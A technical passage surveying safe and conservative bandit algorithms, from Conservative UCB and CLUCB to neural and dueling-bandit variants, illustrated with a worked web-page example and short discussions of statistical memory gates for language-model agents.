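In the example, reducing δ from 0.05 to 1/10,000 makes the interval after 620 tries 13% wider. The company also has to know n in advance. The missing factor of 3 matters little here, because an error probability of 2.4/n instead of 1/n lowers the guaranteed average by less than one click over the whole run.

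However, the guarantee covers only the average across runs, so it could still hold if one run in 10,000 earned nothing. It suits a firm that runs many such experiments better than one whose survival depends on a single run.

### A wrong interval need not break the floor

The validity event is sufficient for safety but not necessary. If a page's true mean lies above its interval, the check is only stricter than it needs to be. Even a lower bound that is too high may do no harm, because the check uses the sum of all the bounds.

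In the example, after 620 tries of the new page and 1,468 baseline rounds, the true budget was about 166 while the learner's estimate was close to zero. Suppose Zonlex had also shown another page 50 times, and this page's lower bound was 0.1 above its true mean. The validity event would have failed, but the error would add only 5 clicks to the estimate, leaving it about 161 below the true budget.

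So the check needs only the total to be right. This total has a close connection to the log. A sample mean is the recorded reward divided by the number of tries, and therefore

> sample mean × number of tries = total reward recorded for that action.

For an action's past tries, the check gives credit equal to the number of tries times the action's lower bound. This equals the total recorded reward minus the number of tries times the half-width. For clicks, which are never negative, the credit cannot exceed the recorded total, even if someone sets σ far too low.

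The page with mean 0.2 got three clicks from five visitors. With σ = 0.1, its lower bound was 0.48, so the check counts 2.4 clicks for it. That overstates its expected reward over five visitors, which is 1, but is less than the three clicks it received. If the next visitors don't click, the recorded total stays at three while the floor keeps rising, so the loss must show up in the check.

### Four sources of error

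We can use the identity to split the error in the check into parts. The derivation is original here: *Conservative Bandits* supplies the definitions but does not contain the split. Let b be the number of baseline rounds before round t, and let v be the value that the algorithm uses for μ₀. For every past try of a new action, distinguish the mean in that round, the reward received and the reward recorded. Then

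> ξₜ = recorded reward from new actions − margin + b · v + lower bound of the proposed action − (1 − α) · t · v.

The margin is the sum, over the new actions, of tries times half-width. (Where the algorithm has replaced a negative lower bound with zero, that action's share of the margin is just its recorded reward.) Now subtract the true budget after the proposed action, which has true means in place of recorded rewards and μ₀ in place of v:

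> ξₜ − true budget = noise + record error + baseline error + next-action error − margin.

The four errors are:

- **Noise:** the sum of reward received minus mean, over past tries of new actions.
- **Record error:** the sum of reward recorded minus reward received, over the same tries.
- **Baseline error:** (b − (1 − α)t) · (v − μ₀).
- **Next-action error:** the proposed action's lower bound minus its true mean.

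The estimate is at or below the truth exactly when the four errors add up to no more than the margin. This is a weaker requirement than the validity event.

Noise partly cancels out, so its sum typically grows like the square root of the number of tries. The margin grows faster by a logarithmic factor, so it can cover the noise. If errors in the record always have the same sign, their sum grows in proportion to the number of tries and eventually exceeds any margin of this kind.

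The effect of an error in the baseline value v depends on b, the number of times the learner has played the baseline. When the learner mostly plays new actions, b is smaller than (1 − α)t and the check is too permissive if v is too low, whereas when it mostly plays the baseline, the check is too permissive if v is too high. The learner usually moves to a better action in the long run, so a v that is too low is the more lasting danger, and the resulting error grows with t.

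The next-action error involves a single round, so for clicks it is at most 1. It doesn't accumulate in the estimate, because the actual reward replaces the forecast in the log once the visitor has seen the page.

The split also shows where the assumption of fixed means matters. The noise term compares each reward with the mean in the same round, so past changes in a new page's mean do not bias the recorded total. The confidence sequences of Howard and colleagues can also cover the running average of means that change over time. But a changing mean makes the forecast for the next action less reliable, and a change in the baseline's mean makes v wrong.

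### A memory gate for language-model agents

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a validity event to decide what a language-model agent should remember. The agent carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. After a task, it can write a lesson into a permanent memory that influences later tasks. A lesson that helped once may do harm in cases that only look similar, or make the agent worse at something it could already do.

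Their gate applies each candidate lesson temporarily and compares the agent's performance with and without it. It estimates how much the lesson improves performance on tasks it should help with, how often it fails on cases chosen to expose overgeneralisation, and how much it worsens performance on tasks the agent already solved. The theorem uses a lower confidence bound for the improvement and upper bounds for the two kinds of harm. A union bound again shows that, with probability at least 1 − p, all three bounds hold for all candidates at once. When they do, any lesson whose bounds meet the thresholds also has a true improvement and true harms that meet them.

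The proof requires fresh test cases that played no part in writing or revising the lesson, and it covers only the distribution those cases come from. If the deployment distribution differs from that one by at most ρ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the true failure rate in deployment can be up to ρ higher than on the test distribution.

This event covers a single round of proposals, unlike the event in Conservative UCB. If each of 100 rounds had an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance that none failed would be only 0.6%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses this problem for edits that an agent makes to itself. It gives each new edit a smaller share of a fixed total error allowance, much as the factor s³ divides δ.

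Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, argue that ruling out any false acceptance over a whole run can block useful updates. They instead limit the expected share of accepted updates that make the agent unacceptably worse. In their experiments, 45.6% of accepted updates were inferior when every apparent improvement was kept, compared with 2.8% under their method. Their guarantee depends on an assumption about how much bias comes from reusing the same validation tasks.

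In Tang and colleagues' benchmark tests, 3.6% of the lessons that the gate accepted were harmful, and without the cases designed to expose overgeneralisation the figure was 10.6%. But the theorem does not apply to this gate, because it compares raw estimates rather than confidence bounds with the thresholds. The gate also picks the cases most likely to expose a failure, whereas the theorem assumes random draws.

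By default it uses 16 such cases and allows a failure rate of 5%, so a lesson must pass all 16. If the cases were random draws, a lesson with a true failure rate of 10% would pass all 16 about 19% of the time. The certified version would need far more data. With three candidates and a total error of 5% split evenly among the three bounds, passing all 16 cases shows only that the failure rate is below 39%. Certifying a failure rate of 5% would take 206 cases with no failures.

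## 2017 to 2026: one model shared by all actions

Conservative UCB computes each action's interval from that action's own rewards. This works for five pages, but ten headlines, ten pictures and ten buttons make 1,000 pages. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the first try of each new page takes nine baseline rounds to offset. Zonlex would therefore need to show the old page to 9,000 visitors to try every new page once, and it would learn almost nothing about each new page from a single visitor.

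This gets worse when the best page depends on the visitor's device, country and past purchases. A learner that treats every combination of page and visitor type as a separate action will try most combinations once or never.

### Learning about a page without showing it

A linear model describes each action by a list of d numbers, its feature vector φ, and assumes that the mean reward is a weighted sum of them:

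> mean reward = θ · φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d.

All actions share the same weights θ, which the learner doesn't know. The features can describe the visitor as well as the page, so the learner doesn't have to start again for a new type of visitor.

Suppose the old page has a mean of 0.5, the same page with a new headline has 0.56, and the old page with a new picture has 0.54. If the effects of the two changes add up, the page with both has a mean of 0.60, and the learner can estimate this without showing that page. The estimate combines three sample means (new headline plus new picture minus old page), so it is less precise than any of them. With 300 visitors to each of the three pages, it is about as precise as an estimate from showing the page with both changes to 100 visitors.

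### CLUCB: the worst weights in an ellipsoid

Kazerouni and colleagues built a safety check on this model. Their algorithm, conservative linear UCB or CLUCB, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2017. It estimates the weights by least squares from all earlier rounds in which it did not play the baseline action:

> V = c · I + sum of φφᵀ, and θ̂ = V⁻¹ · (sum of reward × φ).

The small constant c keeps V invertible and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. The matrix V measures how much data there is about each direction in the space of features. The confidence set contains every θ with

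> (θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) ≤ β².

This is an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in directions with plenty of data and long in directions with little. Its radius is

> β = σ · √(d · ln((1 + (N + 1) · D²/c)/δ)) + √c · B,

where N is the number of rounds used for the estimate, and D and B are known limits on the lengths of the feature vectors and of θ. The first term covers noise, and the second covers the pull towards zero.

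The bounds for an action are the lowest and highest values of θ · φ over all θ in the ellipsoid, which are θ̂ · φ ± β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ). If each page has a single feature that no other page shares, the half-width after s tries of a page is β/√(s + c), the same form as in Conservative UCB.

In each round CLUCB proposes the action with the highest upper bound. It then adds the feature vector of this action to those of all earlier non-baseline rounds, giving a single vector z, and looks for the weights in the ellipsoid that make θ · z as small as possible. It plays the proposed action if

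> lowest θ · z + known rewards of the baseline rounds ≥ (1 − α) · (what the baseline would have earned so far).

Otherwise it plays the baseline. The baseline can be a policy that shows different pages to different visitors. The right-hand side is then the sum of the policy's mean rewards for each visitor.

Summing the feature vectors first makes the check much less strict. With 20 pages that have separate features, 50 visitors to each page, and c = 1, adding up a separate lower bound for each visit would subtract about 140β from the estimated total. The lowest value of θ · z is only about 31β below the estimate, because no single θ in the ellipsoid gives the lowest value for all 20 pages at once.

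### One event for every action

Kazerouni and colleagues take the radius β from an earlier theorem, which guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true θ lies in the ellipsoid in every round. When this validity event holds, the lowest θ · φ in the ellipsoid is at most the true mean for every φ. The lower bounds for all 1,000 pages are then valid at once, as are those for any page added later. The same is true for infinitely many actions, where a union bound over actions would be useless.

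The shared model narrows the intervals mainly by pooling data across actions, although its larger radius offsets part of the gain. The union bound has a smaller effect, because the number of actions enters it only through a logarithm. Suppose 100,000 visitors are spread evenly over the 1,000 pages, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Separate intervals, using the corrected union bound, have a half-width of 0.35. A linear model with one feature for each headline, picture and button has d = 30 and, with c = B = 1, a half-width of 0.20. Its estimate for each page is as precise as if the page had 3,600 visitors of its own instead of 100, but the multiplier in the half-width is more than three times as large.

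The worst-case regret bounds are similar. Ignoring logarithms, the learning term is of order d√n for the linear model and √(Kn) for K separate actions, so the linear bound is better only when K exceeds d², which is 900 in this example.

### A growing cost and a fixed one

The regret of CLUCB has two parts. The first is the regret of the optimistic rule in the rounds where the check lets it act, which grows like d√n · ln n. The second is the number of baseline rounds times the baseline's largest gap to the best action. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the second part stays below a fixed limit however long the run is, whereas in the 2016 bound it grows with the logarithm of n.

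Their proof again looks at the last round in which the check blocked an action. Let r be the baseline's lowest mean reward and Δ its smallest gap to the best action. Apart from estimation error, each exploratory round adds at least αr + Δ to the budget, because the optimistic rule aims at the best action. The total estimation error after N such rounds grows only like √N · ln N. Beyond some N the gains are larger than the error, and the learner never needs the baseline again. The proof limits the number of baseline rounds to

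> 1 + 114 · d² · (B√c + σ)² / (αr · (αr + Δ)) · (a squared logarithm that does not depend on n).

(The printed theorem omits the factor αr from the denominator, although the last step of the proof produces it.) For d = 4, σ = 0.5, α = 0.1, r = 0.5, Δ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and all other constants equal to 1, this is about 48 million rounds. So the loss from caution is fixed, but a company can't use the theorem to judge whether that loss is acceptable.

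Kazerouni and colleagues got more encouraging results in simulations. They drew 100 actions with four random features each, used noise with σ = 1, and took the tenth-best action as the baseline. They set δ = 0.001 and averaged over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds. At first CLUCB played only the baseline, so its regret per round was flat. It then approached the regret of the unconstrained linear rule, sooner for larger α. In the first 1,000 rounds, CLUCB never broke the running constraint at any α they tried, while the unconstrained rule broke it in many rounds, most often when α was small. Because the rewards came from a linear model, the experiment could not show what happens when rewards are not linear.

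A second version, CLUCB2, handles an unknown baseline by bounding the baseline and the new actions separately, which makes it more cautious still.

### When no surplus can absorb a mistake

CLUCB can try an action it has no information about as soon as the budget covers the worst case. The per-action constraint rules this out, because the learner needs data to prove that a new action is safe but cannot play the action to get that data.

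Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, get around this by making small changes to the baseline. Their main example is a clinical trial in which an action is a mixture of treatments and the baseline is the best mixture known so far. Their algorithm, SEGE, explores with

> (1 − ρ) · baseline action + ρ · random action.

In a linear model, the mean of a mixture of two actions is the same mixture of their means. Given a limit on the length of θ, the learner can calculate how bad the random action could be and choose ρ small enough that the mixture's mean always stays above the threshold. The permitted ρ is proportional to the distance between the baseline's mean and the threshold. This distance limits how much the learner can explore in each round, and unused exploration does not carry over to later rounds.

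In their simulation, the baseline has a mean of 2.24, the threshold is 1.79, and ρ is 0.224. The worst available action has a mean of 0.40. Mixing it into the baseline at rate ρ still gives a mean of 1.83, which is above the threshold. An exploratory round of this kind earns about 0.19 less than the baseline on average.

Once the learner has enough data in every direction of the feature space, it plays the action that looks best if that action's lower bound is above the threshold. It can also start mixing around an action better than the baseline once it finds one. Across 250 simulated runs, SEGE stayed above the threshold in every round, while CLUCB fell below it early on. CLUCB is allowed to do this because it only has to satisfy the running constraint. SEGE's regret was higher at first, as expected from a stricter rule.

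SEGE explores in this way up to order √n times, but Moradipari and colleagues showed that order ln n is enough. The best action's true mean exceeds the threshold by a margin equal to its gap to the baseline plus the α share of the baseline's reward. Its lower bound is at most two half-widths below its true mean. So when two half-widths are smaller than the margin, the best action is certain to pass the check, and the learner can stop the mixed exploration. The amount of data this requires grows only like ln n, because β² does.

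Their bound on the number of exploratory rounds also grows like 1/α⁴, so halving α multiplies it by sixteen. One factor of 1/α² comes from the smaller distance to the threshold, and the other from the smaller ρ, which makes each exploratory round less informative. In a simulation with a baseline of 0.5 and α = 0.2, the exploratory actions had a mean of about 0.475, and the algorithm stayed above the threshold of 0.4 throughout the first 3,000 rounds.

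Mixing works for doses, prices or power settings because a learner can change them a little at a time, but it does not work for distinct pages. Showing a new page to 5% of visitors does not replace mixing, because each of those visitors still faces the full risk of the new page.

### Optimism about the constraint as well

Often the quantity to limit is a side effect rather than the reward. The learner then measures both, and each has its own unknown weights. The pessimistic approach allows only actions that are safe for every set of weights in the ellipsoid. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, instead allow every action that is safe for at least one. Their algorithm, DOSLB, plays the allowed action with the highest upper bound on reward. It will break the constraint, but they prove that its total violation over n rounds grows only like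 √n, up to logarithmic factors.

They accept this for several reasons. Pessimistic methods need a region of actions known in advance to be safe, and their regret grows as that region shrinks. Safety limits are also rarely sharp in practice. A patient whose liver function score is slightly beyond the limit fares practically the same as one whose score is just inside it, and engineers usually build in large safety factors. Finally, the constraint applies only to the mean, so some patients will suffer side effects even from a treatment that satisfies it.

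Chen and colleagues also prove that no method avoids the problem entirely. Take a dose x between 0 and 1 whose benefit is x and whose side effect is ax, with a limit of 0.25 on the side effect. If a is 0.45, the best permitted dose is 0.56. If a is 0.55, the best permitted dose is 0.45. Until there is enough data to tell the two cases apart, any dose is either clearly too low in the first case or clearly too high in the second. Longer runs can distinguish closer values of a, but some values are always too close to tell apart. For every algorithm, there is a problem of this kind in which either the lost benefit or the excess side effect adds up to order √n.

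DOSLB incurs this loss in safety rather than in benefit. Under mild conditions, its lost benefit grows only like the square of ln n, and so does the total amount by which it exceeds the limit plus any fixed tolerance ε. Pessimistic methods avoid all violations but lose benefit of order √n.

Chen and colleagues count the excess in each round separately, so good rounds can't offset bad ones, although they can under the running constraint. In *Constrained learning in the bandit setting*, Chen (2024) proves that with a finite list of separate actions, both the lost reward and the total excess can be logarithmic in n.

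A small average excess over 10,000 patients does not protect the first patients. At the start every dose is plausibly safe, so they may get doses far above the limit. The design also doesn't help a company like Zonlex, whose constraint is on the reward itself. The action with the highest upper bound is then always plausibly safe, so DOSLB would behave just like an optimistic learner without a constraint.

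*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) has two variants. The first starts from a known safe action and, with high probability, never breaks the constraint. Its regret bound includes a factor of 1 plus the safe action's gap in reward divided by its safety margin. If the safe action is 0.1 worse than the best one and 0.05 inside the limit, this factor triples the bound. The second variant doesn't need a known safe action, only that some action meets the constraints, but it lacks the first variant's guarantee of zero violations.

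### Beyond linear models

Mean rewards are often not weighted sums of features. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extended the running constraint to general models, including neural networks. It uses costs instead of rewards, so the learner's total cost must stay below 1 + α times the baseline's.

For a neural network there is no simple ellipsoid of plausible weights. They use a predictor that updates after every exploratory round, and assume a limit R on how much its total squared error can exceed that of the best function in a chosen family. They also assume that the true cost function belongs to the family. The predictions then cannot stay far from the true costs for long, and this gives the margin in the check:

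> predicted cost of exploratory rounds + known cost of baseline rounds + 16 · √(N · (R + ln(4/δ))) ≤ (1 + α) · (baseline's total cost).

The learner proposes actions at random, and is less likely to propose those with higher predicted costs. With five actions and an exploration parameter of 100, it proposes an action with probability 1/15 if the action's predicted cost is 0.1 above the lowest, and with probability 1/55 if it is 0.5 above.

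With K actions, the regret is of order √(KnR) + KR/(αr(αr + Δ)), where r is now the baseline's lowest cost. For very wide networks that satisfy some technical conditions, R grows like ln n, so the regret added by the safety check grows slowly, whereas in CLUCB it stays fixed.

The margin is large. After 1,000 exploratory rounds, with δ = 0.05 and R = 1 (the smallest value the paper allows), it is about 1,170, even though the total loss over those rounds can't exceed 1,000. Before the first exploratory round, the margin as printed is zero because N counts only earlier rounds, so the first proposed action can pass on an untrained prediction alone. Counting the current round in N would fix this.

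Deb and colleagues tested two such algorithms on classification data turned into bandit problems, with a loss of 0.01 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. On six datasets, over 5,000 rounds, both algorithms had lower regret than a conservative linear method, and the researchers report that the performance constraint held. But they used networks with only 100 units per layer and tuned the exploration parameter instead of taking it from the theorem, so the results are evidence for the method and not for its guarantee. They leave the per-action constraint for general models to future work.

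Two other extensions share data between learners. In *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025), each agent has its own linear problem, and the agents cooperate to raise the whole network's reward while each satisfies the per-action constraint. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the same constraint to several related tasks at once. The learner knows a baseline action and its reward in every round.

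### A shared mistake

With separate intervals, a mistake about one page affects only that page, but a shared model spreads it to other pages. In the four-page example, the new picture might contradict the new headline, so that the page with both has a true mean of 0.30 instead of 0.60. The linear model still fits the old page and the two pages with one change perfectly, because three weights can match any three means, so data from those pages cannot reveal the error. After 2,500 visitors to each of the three, the ellipsoid (with σ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and c = B = 1) gives the fourth page a lower bound of about 0.46, so a per-action check with a threshold of 0.45 would allow it.

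A neural network could represent such a clash, but a larger family of functions usually means a larger R, which makes the check stricter. A larger family also doesn't help if it still can't represent the clash, or if the features leave out its cause.

Showing the fourth page doesn't repair the linear model either. With equal numbers of visitors to all four pages, the least-squares estimates settle close to these values:

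| Page | True mean | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old page | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| New headline | 0.56 | 0.485 |
| New picture | 0.54 | 0.465 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.375 |

All four estimates are now off by 0.075, including the one for the page Zonlex has used for years. More visitors narrow the confidence intervals but don't correct the estimates.

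## 2020 to 2026: bounds too loose to let the learner learn

A safety check can reduce reward in two ways. Some new actions really are worse than the baseline, so the learner must build up a surplus before trying them. Others only look worse because their confidence intervals are wide. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* separates these effects in a 2020 simulation, which compares the usual Conservative UCB with a version whose check uses the true means, which no real learner knows. Regret was almost the same as for plain UCB when the check used the true means, but much higher when it used lower bounds. In this test, loose bounds rather than the running constraint itself caused nearly all of the extra regret.

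The earlier example with one new page of mean 0.6 is an extreme case of this. An exact check would never block the page, so all 1,468 baseline rounds came from the width of the interval. With the ten pages of mean 0.2, however, even a learner with an exact check needs the 1,050 baseline rounds.

### One allowance for luck

Conservative UCB multiplies each new action's lower bound by the number of times the action has been tried, then adds up the results. This total allows for every sample mean being too high by a full half-width at once. With ten pages that is very unlikely, because some sample means will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel.

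The first repair in the 2020 work is to start from the total reward received and subtract a single allowance for luck. If N is the number of rounds in which the learner did not play the baseline, the check becomes

> reward received in those N rounds − allowance + known rewards of the baseline rounds + lower bound of the proposed action ≥ (1 − α) · (what the baseline would have earned so far),

where

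> allowance = σ · √(2NL) + (2/3) · L, and L = ln(3N²/δ).

The allowance comes from an inequality for martingales, which are running totals whose next change has mean zero given the past. The difference between a reward and its mean is such a change. This is true even though the learner uses past data to choose its actions, because it chooses each one before it sees the reward.

Suppose Zonlex has shown ten new pages to 100 visitors each, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. Ten separate intervals, using the corrected union bound, subtract 318 clicks from the recorded total, while the single allowance subtracts 107. Each baseline round, which shows a visitor the old page, adds 0.05 to the budget, so the learner needs about 4,200 fewer of these rounds with the single allowance. With only one new page, there are no errors to cancel across pages, and the repair only lowers the number of baseline rounds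 from 1,468 to about 1,300.

In general, the saving is a factor of about √K for K pages with equal traffic. For a linear model with d features it is about √d, because the deduction from the ellipsoid grows like √(dN) and the allowance only like √N. The researchers could not prove that the new check is tighter in every case. They also give the ellipsoid and the martingale bound an error probability of δ each, so the probability that at least one fails can be as high as 2δ, whereas their theorem gives δ. Splitting δ between the two would fix this and loosen the bounds only slightly.

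The proved regret is of the same order as for CLUCB, the linear algorithm from 2017. A better estimate of past reward doesn't change how much reward is lost to exploration. A learner that has to learn about d directions can still lose reward of order d√N, and it needs a surplus to cover that loss.

### A second choice when the first one fails

When the check blocks the proposed action, Conservative UCB plays the baseline. The second repair is to play instead the action with the highest upper bound among those that pass the check, provided this bound is above the baseline's mean. An ICML referee asked about this rule in 2016.

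Suppose the lower bound on the budget is 0.2 before the round, the baseline's mean is 0.5 and the floor rises by 0.45:

| Page | Lower bound | Upper bound | Lower bound on the budget after playing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Conservative UCB proposes page A, which fails the check, so it shows the old page. The variant that Wu and colleagues recommended for practical use would show page C, which has the highest lower bound. This builds up the budget, but page C can't be better than 0.60, and the learner already has a lot of information about it. The new rule picks page B, which might be much better.

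The version of this algorithm for linear models is called CLUCB2. It is unrelated to the CLUCB2 that Kazerouni and colleagues designed for unknown baselines.

### How much the repairs gained

The main test used ten actions with rewards of 0 or 1 and means drawn at random between 0.25 and 0.75. The fourth-best action was the baseline, α was 0.05, and each run lasted a million rounds. The researchers generated 70 such problems, simulated each 40 times, and reported in detail the one on which their algorithm had the smallest relative advantage. On that problem, the single allowance alone reduced the regret of Conservative UCB by 43%, the new choice of action alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. On the average problem, the gain was close to the largest they observed.

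In a linear test with 30 actions and 100 features, the new way of choosing actions accounted for nearly all of the improvement. It reduced regret by 38% in the least favourable problem. The single allowance made no significant difference in that problem, though it did help on average. The new rule did at least as well as an exact check, which is possible because the learner with the exact check still returned to the baseline whenever its first choice failed.

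The researchers also used the Jester dataset, in which people rate jokes from −10 to 10. They took 40 jokes and the 19,181 users who had rated all of them, and described each joke by 35 features. The learner had to find a new user's favourite joke, with the tenth-best joke as the baseline and α = 0.01. Over 100,000 rounds, its regret was less than half that of CLUCB. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because no real user would rate 100,000 jokes, and the ratings were generated from the fitted linear model plus normal noise, so the linear assumption was true by construction.

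### Checking less often

A manager may look at the revenue only every few days. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* therefore includes a version in which the learner must be above the floor only at checkpoints, which come every T rounds. The check allows an action if the learner could still reach the floor by the next checkpoint by playing only the baseline after that action.

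With a checkpoint after every 1,000 visitors, μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the learner can show the first 100 visitors any page. If none of them clicks, the total is 45 clicks below the floor, and showing the old page to the remaining 900 visitors makes up exactly those 45 clicks.

In simulations with 20,000 rounds, regret moved closer to that of plain UCB as the checkpoints became less frequent. A small difference remained even with a single checkpoint at the end, because the pessimistic estimate still blocked some actions. The theorem gives little guidance on how far apart the checkpoints should be. For the linear problem with d = 4 used earlier to evaluate the CLUCB bound, it guarantees a benefit only for intervals of nearly six billion visitors.

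This version relaxes the constraint and leaves the bounds as they are. In the Jester test, the learner fell below the floor before the first checkpoint, which the rule permits. The learner has this extra freedom only if it knows when the next checkpoint will come. If the manager may check at any time, the learner has to stay above the floor in every round.

### How much baseline play is unavoidable

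The reduction framework of Yang and colleagues, which shortened the wait for BudgetFirst, gives a general formula for the surplus that exploration needs. Let Δ₀ again be the gap between the best action and the baseline. If the regret of N exploratory rounds is at most C√N, the total falls below the floor by at most

> C²/(4(αμ₀ + Δ₀)),

and dividing this by αμ₀ gives the number of baseline rounds. The earlier example, with C = 5 and αμ₀ = 0.05, left out Δ₀ and needed 2,500 baseline rounds. If Δ₀ is 0.1, 833 are enough.

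A surplus of this size is enough, and in the worst case the learner can't manage with much less. If every algorithm has regret of at least order √N on some problem, then every algorithm also needs a surplus of the matching order on some problem. Yang and colleagues used this argument to prove the first lower bound for conservative linear bandits. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound matches what CLUCB and the 2020 algorithm achieve. The repairs therefore can't improve the worst-case order, but they can improve the constants, and on ordinary problems they can still halve the regret.

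The formula also shows why loose bounds require so many baseline rounds. When the learner doesn't know the means, the total distance between the true means and their lower bounds adds to C, which is squared in the formula. Intervals twice as wide therefore require about four times as many baseline rounds. In the example with one new page, halving the width reduced the baseline rounds from 1,468 to 289, a factor of about five. The factor is larger than four because the logarithm in the interval is also smaller after fewer tries.

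### Charging twice for one error

If the baseline's mean is also uncertain, the check can lose accuracy in another way, which Cheng analysed in a preprint of September 2026. Suppose someone proposes an exact copy of the old page. The learner knows that the two pages are identical, so they have the same interval, from ℓ to U. Showing the copy changes the budget by μ − (1 − α)μ = αμ, which is at least αℓ. A check that bounds the two pages separately uses the lowest value for the copy and the highest for the old page, and obtains ℓ − (1 − α)U. The difference is

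> αℓ − (ℓ − (1 − α)U) = (1 − α) · (U − ℓ).

With an interval from 0.45 to 0.55 and α = 0.1, the separate check counts each showing of the copy as a loss of 0.045, when it is actually a gain of at least 0.045. The error comes from assuming that the same page has a mean of both 0.45 and 0.55.

Pages that only resemble the baseline have the same problem to a lesser degree. In a linear model, let x and b be the feature vectors of the new page and the baseline, and write ‖v‖ for √(vᵀV⁻¹v). The separate check subtracts β(‖x‖ + (1 − α)‖b‖) from the estimated change in the budget. A joint check uses the weights in the ellipsoid that make the difference between the two pages worst, and subtracts β‖x − (1 − α)b‖. The features the two pages share largely cancel in this difference, and by the triangle inequality the joint check never subtracts more than the separate one.

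### Debts that the learner can't pay off

The simplest way to track the budget is to record a lower bound for each action when the learner plays it and never update that bound. Cheng calls such an account frozen. It is valid, but if a page looked risky on its first day, the low bounds recorded then stay in the account even after thousands of visitors have shown the page to be good.

Conservative UCB doesn't have this problem, because it applies the current lower bounds to past rounds too. In the example with one new page, freezing each charge at its first value increases the number of baseline rounds the learner needs from 1,468 to about 4,500. The new page's lower bound still passes 0.45 after 2,335 tries, but the later data cannot reduce the charges for the earlier tries.

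The preprint's refreshed account recalculates the bound for the whole history with the current ellipsoid, then keeps the higher of the old and new values. The recalculated bound can be lower than the old one because a new ellipsoid does not always lie inside the previous one. Both values are valid on the same event, so the higher one is too.

Cheng tested these accounts in a simulated linear problem with five features, noise of standard deviation 0.3 and α = 0.05. Each run started with 20 past observations, which either covered a variety of actions or came only from the baseline. 200 rounds followed, with 32 new candidates in each. The table gives the share of rounds in which the learner returned to the baseline, averaged over 256 runs.

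| Check | Diverse history | Baseline-only history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate bounds, frozen | 88.2% | 94.1% |
| Joint bound, frozen | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| Separate bounds, recalculated | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Joint bound, refreshed | 0.5% | 12.1% |

With a diverse history, the joint bound accounts for most of the improvement. With data only from the baseline, the joint bound alone hardly helps, because the learner knows almost nothing about how the candidates differ from the baseline. The safety check then counts a large possible loss for each of the learner's first tries, and a frozen account never lowers those estimates. Recalculating separate bounds does not help much either, so the learner needs both changes.

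None of the methods with a safety check broke the constraint. If a single setting has no failures in 256 runs, we can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 1.2%. The problem was also easy. The baseline's mean was 1, the floor was 0.95 and no candidate was worse than 0.91, so a try could reduce the budget by at most 0.04. When the candidates ranged from 0.52 to 1.48 and the history came only from the baseline, the refreshed learner earned 1.20 times the baseline's reward, while a learner without a check earned 1.35 times the baseline's reward.

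The rewards followed the linear model exactly and the learner knew the noise scale, so the test did not measure what happens when the model is wrong. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its acknowledgments list help from ChatGPT with the analysis, code and figures. The inequality between joint and separate bounds is easy to verify by hand, but the percentages need independent replication.

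### When more data does not tighten the bound

In preference learning, a shared error can make a check useless. The learner shows a user two items and sees only which one the user prefers. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which Deb and colleagues use in their 2026 work on conservative dueling bandits, each item has a utility f and

> probability that x beats y = 1/(1 + exp(f(y) − f(x))).

Adding the same amount to every utility changes none of these probabilities. Deb and colleagues built a small example in which this makes CLUCB's check too strict. Each round offers two items with utility 0.5 + g · u, where u is random between 0 and 1 and g is (1 − α)/4. The 0.5 is common to all items, so it cancels in every comparison and cannot be learned from the data. As a result, the confidence set always contains weights with 0 in its place. With α = 0.1, the lower bound on a proposed pair's utility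 is at most 0.225 per round, while the baseline's known utility is at least 0.5. The learner has to return to the baseline in at least 45% of all rounds, however long it runs, even though the baseline is always the worse of the two items and so no choice could have broken the constraint.

If the learner knows the baseline's utilities, it can subtract the baseline's features from the candidate's before computing the bound. The unknown 0.5 then cancels, just as the shared error does in Cheng's joint bound.

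The algorithms in the dueling paper avoid absolute utilities altogether. They give each item a score, its probability of beating the best item available, which is at most one half. The running constraint then applies to the better item in each pair:

> total score of the better items shown ≥ (1 − α) · total score of the baseline items, in every round.

For linear utilities, the algorithm is MaxInP-BC. It drops every item that is provably worse than another, and proposes the most uncertain pair among the rest. From the width of the ellipsoid it computes a limit c on how far any remaining item can be below the best one. An item within c of the best has a score of at least 1/2 − c/4, so the pair adds

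> 1/2 − c/4 − (1 − α) · baseline score

to the account. If this would make the account negative, the learner shows the baseline next to the remaining item it is least certain about relative to the baseline. The constraint counts only the better item, so this pair is safe whatever the second item is. It also produces useful data, whereas showing the baseline against itself would produce only a coin flip. The account is a frozen one, but Deb and colleagues prove that the number of returns to the baseline stays below a fixed limit.

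### Narrowing the intervals by hand

All the repairs above come with a proof that the new bound is still valid. An easier way to explore more is to multiply the width of the intervals by a small number and see whether anything goes wrong. In their experiments, Deb and colleagues multiplied the radius of the ellipsoid by 0.05 for MaxInP-BC and by 0.02 for the same learner without a constraint. They chose these numbers by a grid search on separate simulated problems, and for MaxInP-BC they looked for the lowest regret among settings that met the constraint.

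With 50 items, ten features and α = 0.05, the unconstrained learner's total score fell to 84% of the baseline's on average and stayed below the required 95% for about the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC's average never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's. A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, handles general utility functions and also had no violations, again with tuned settings.

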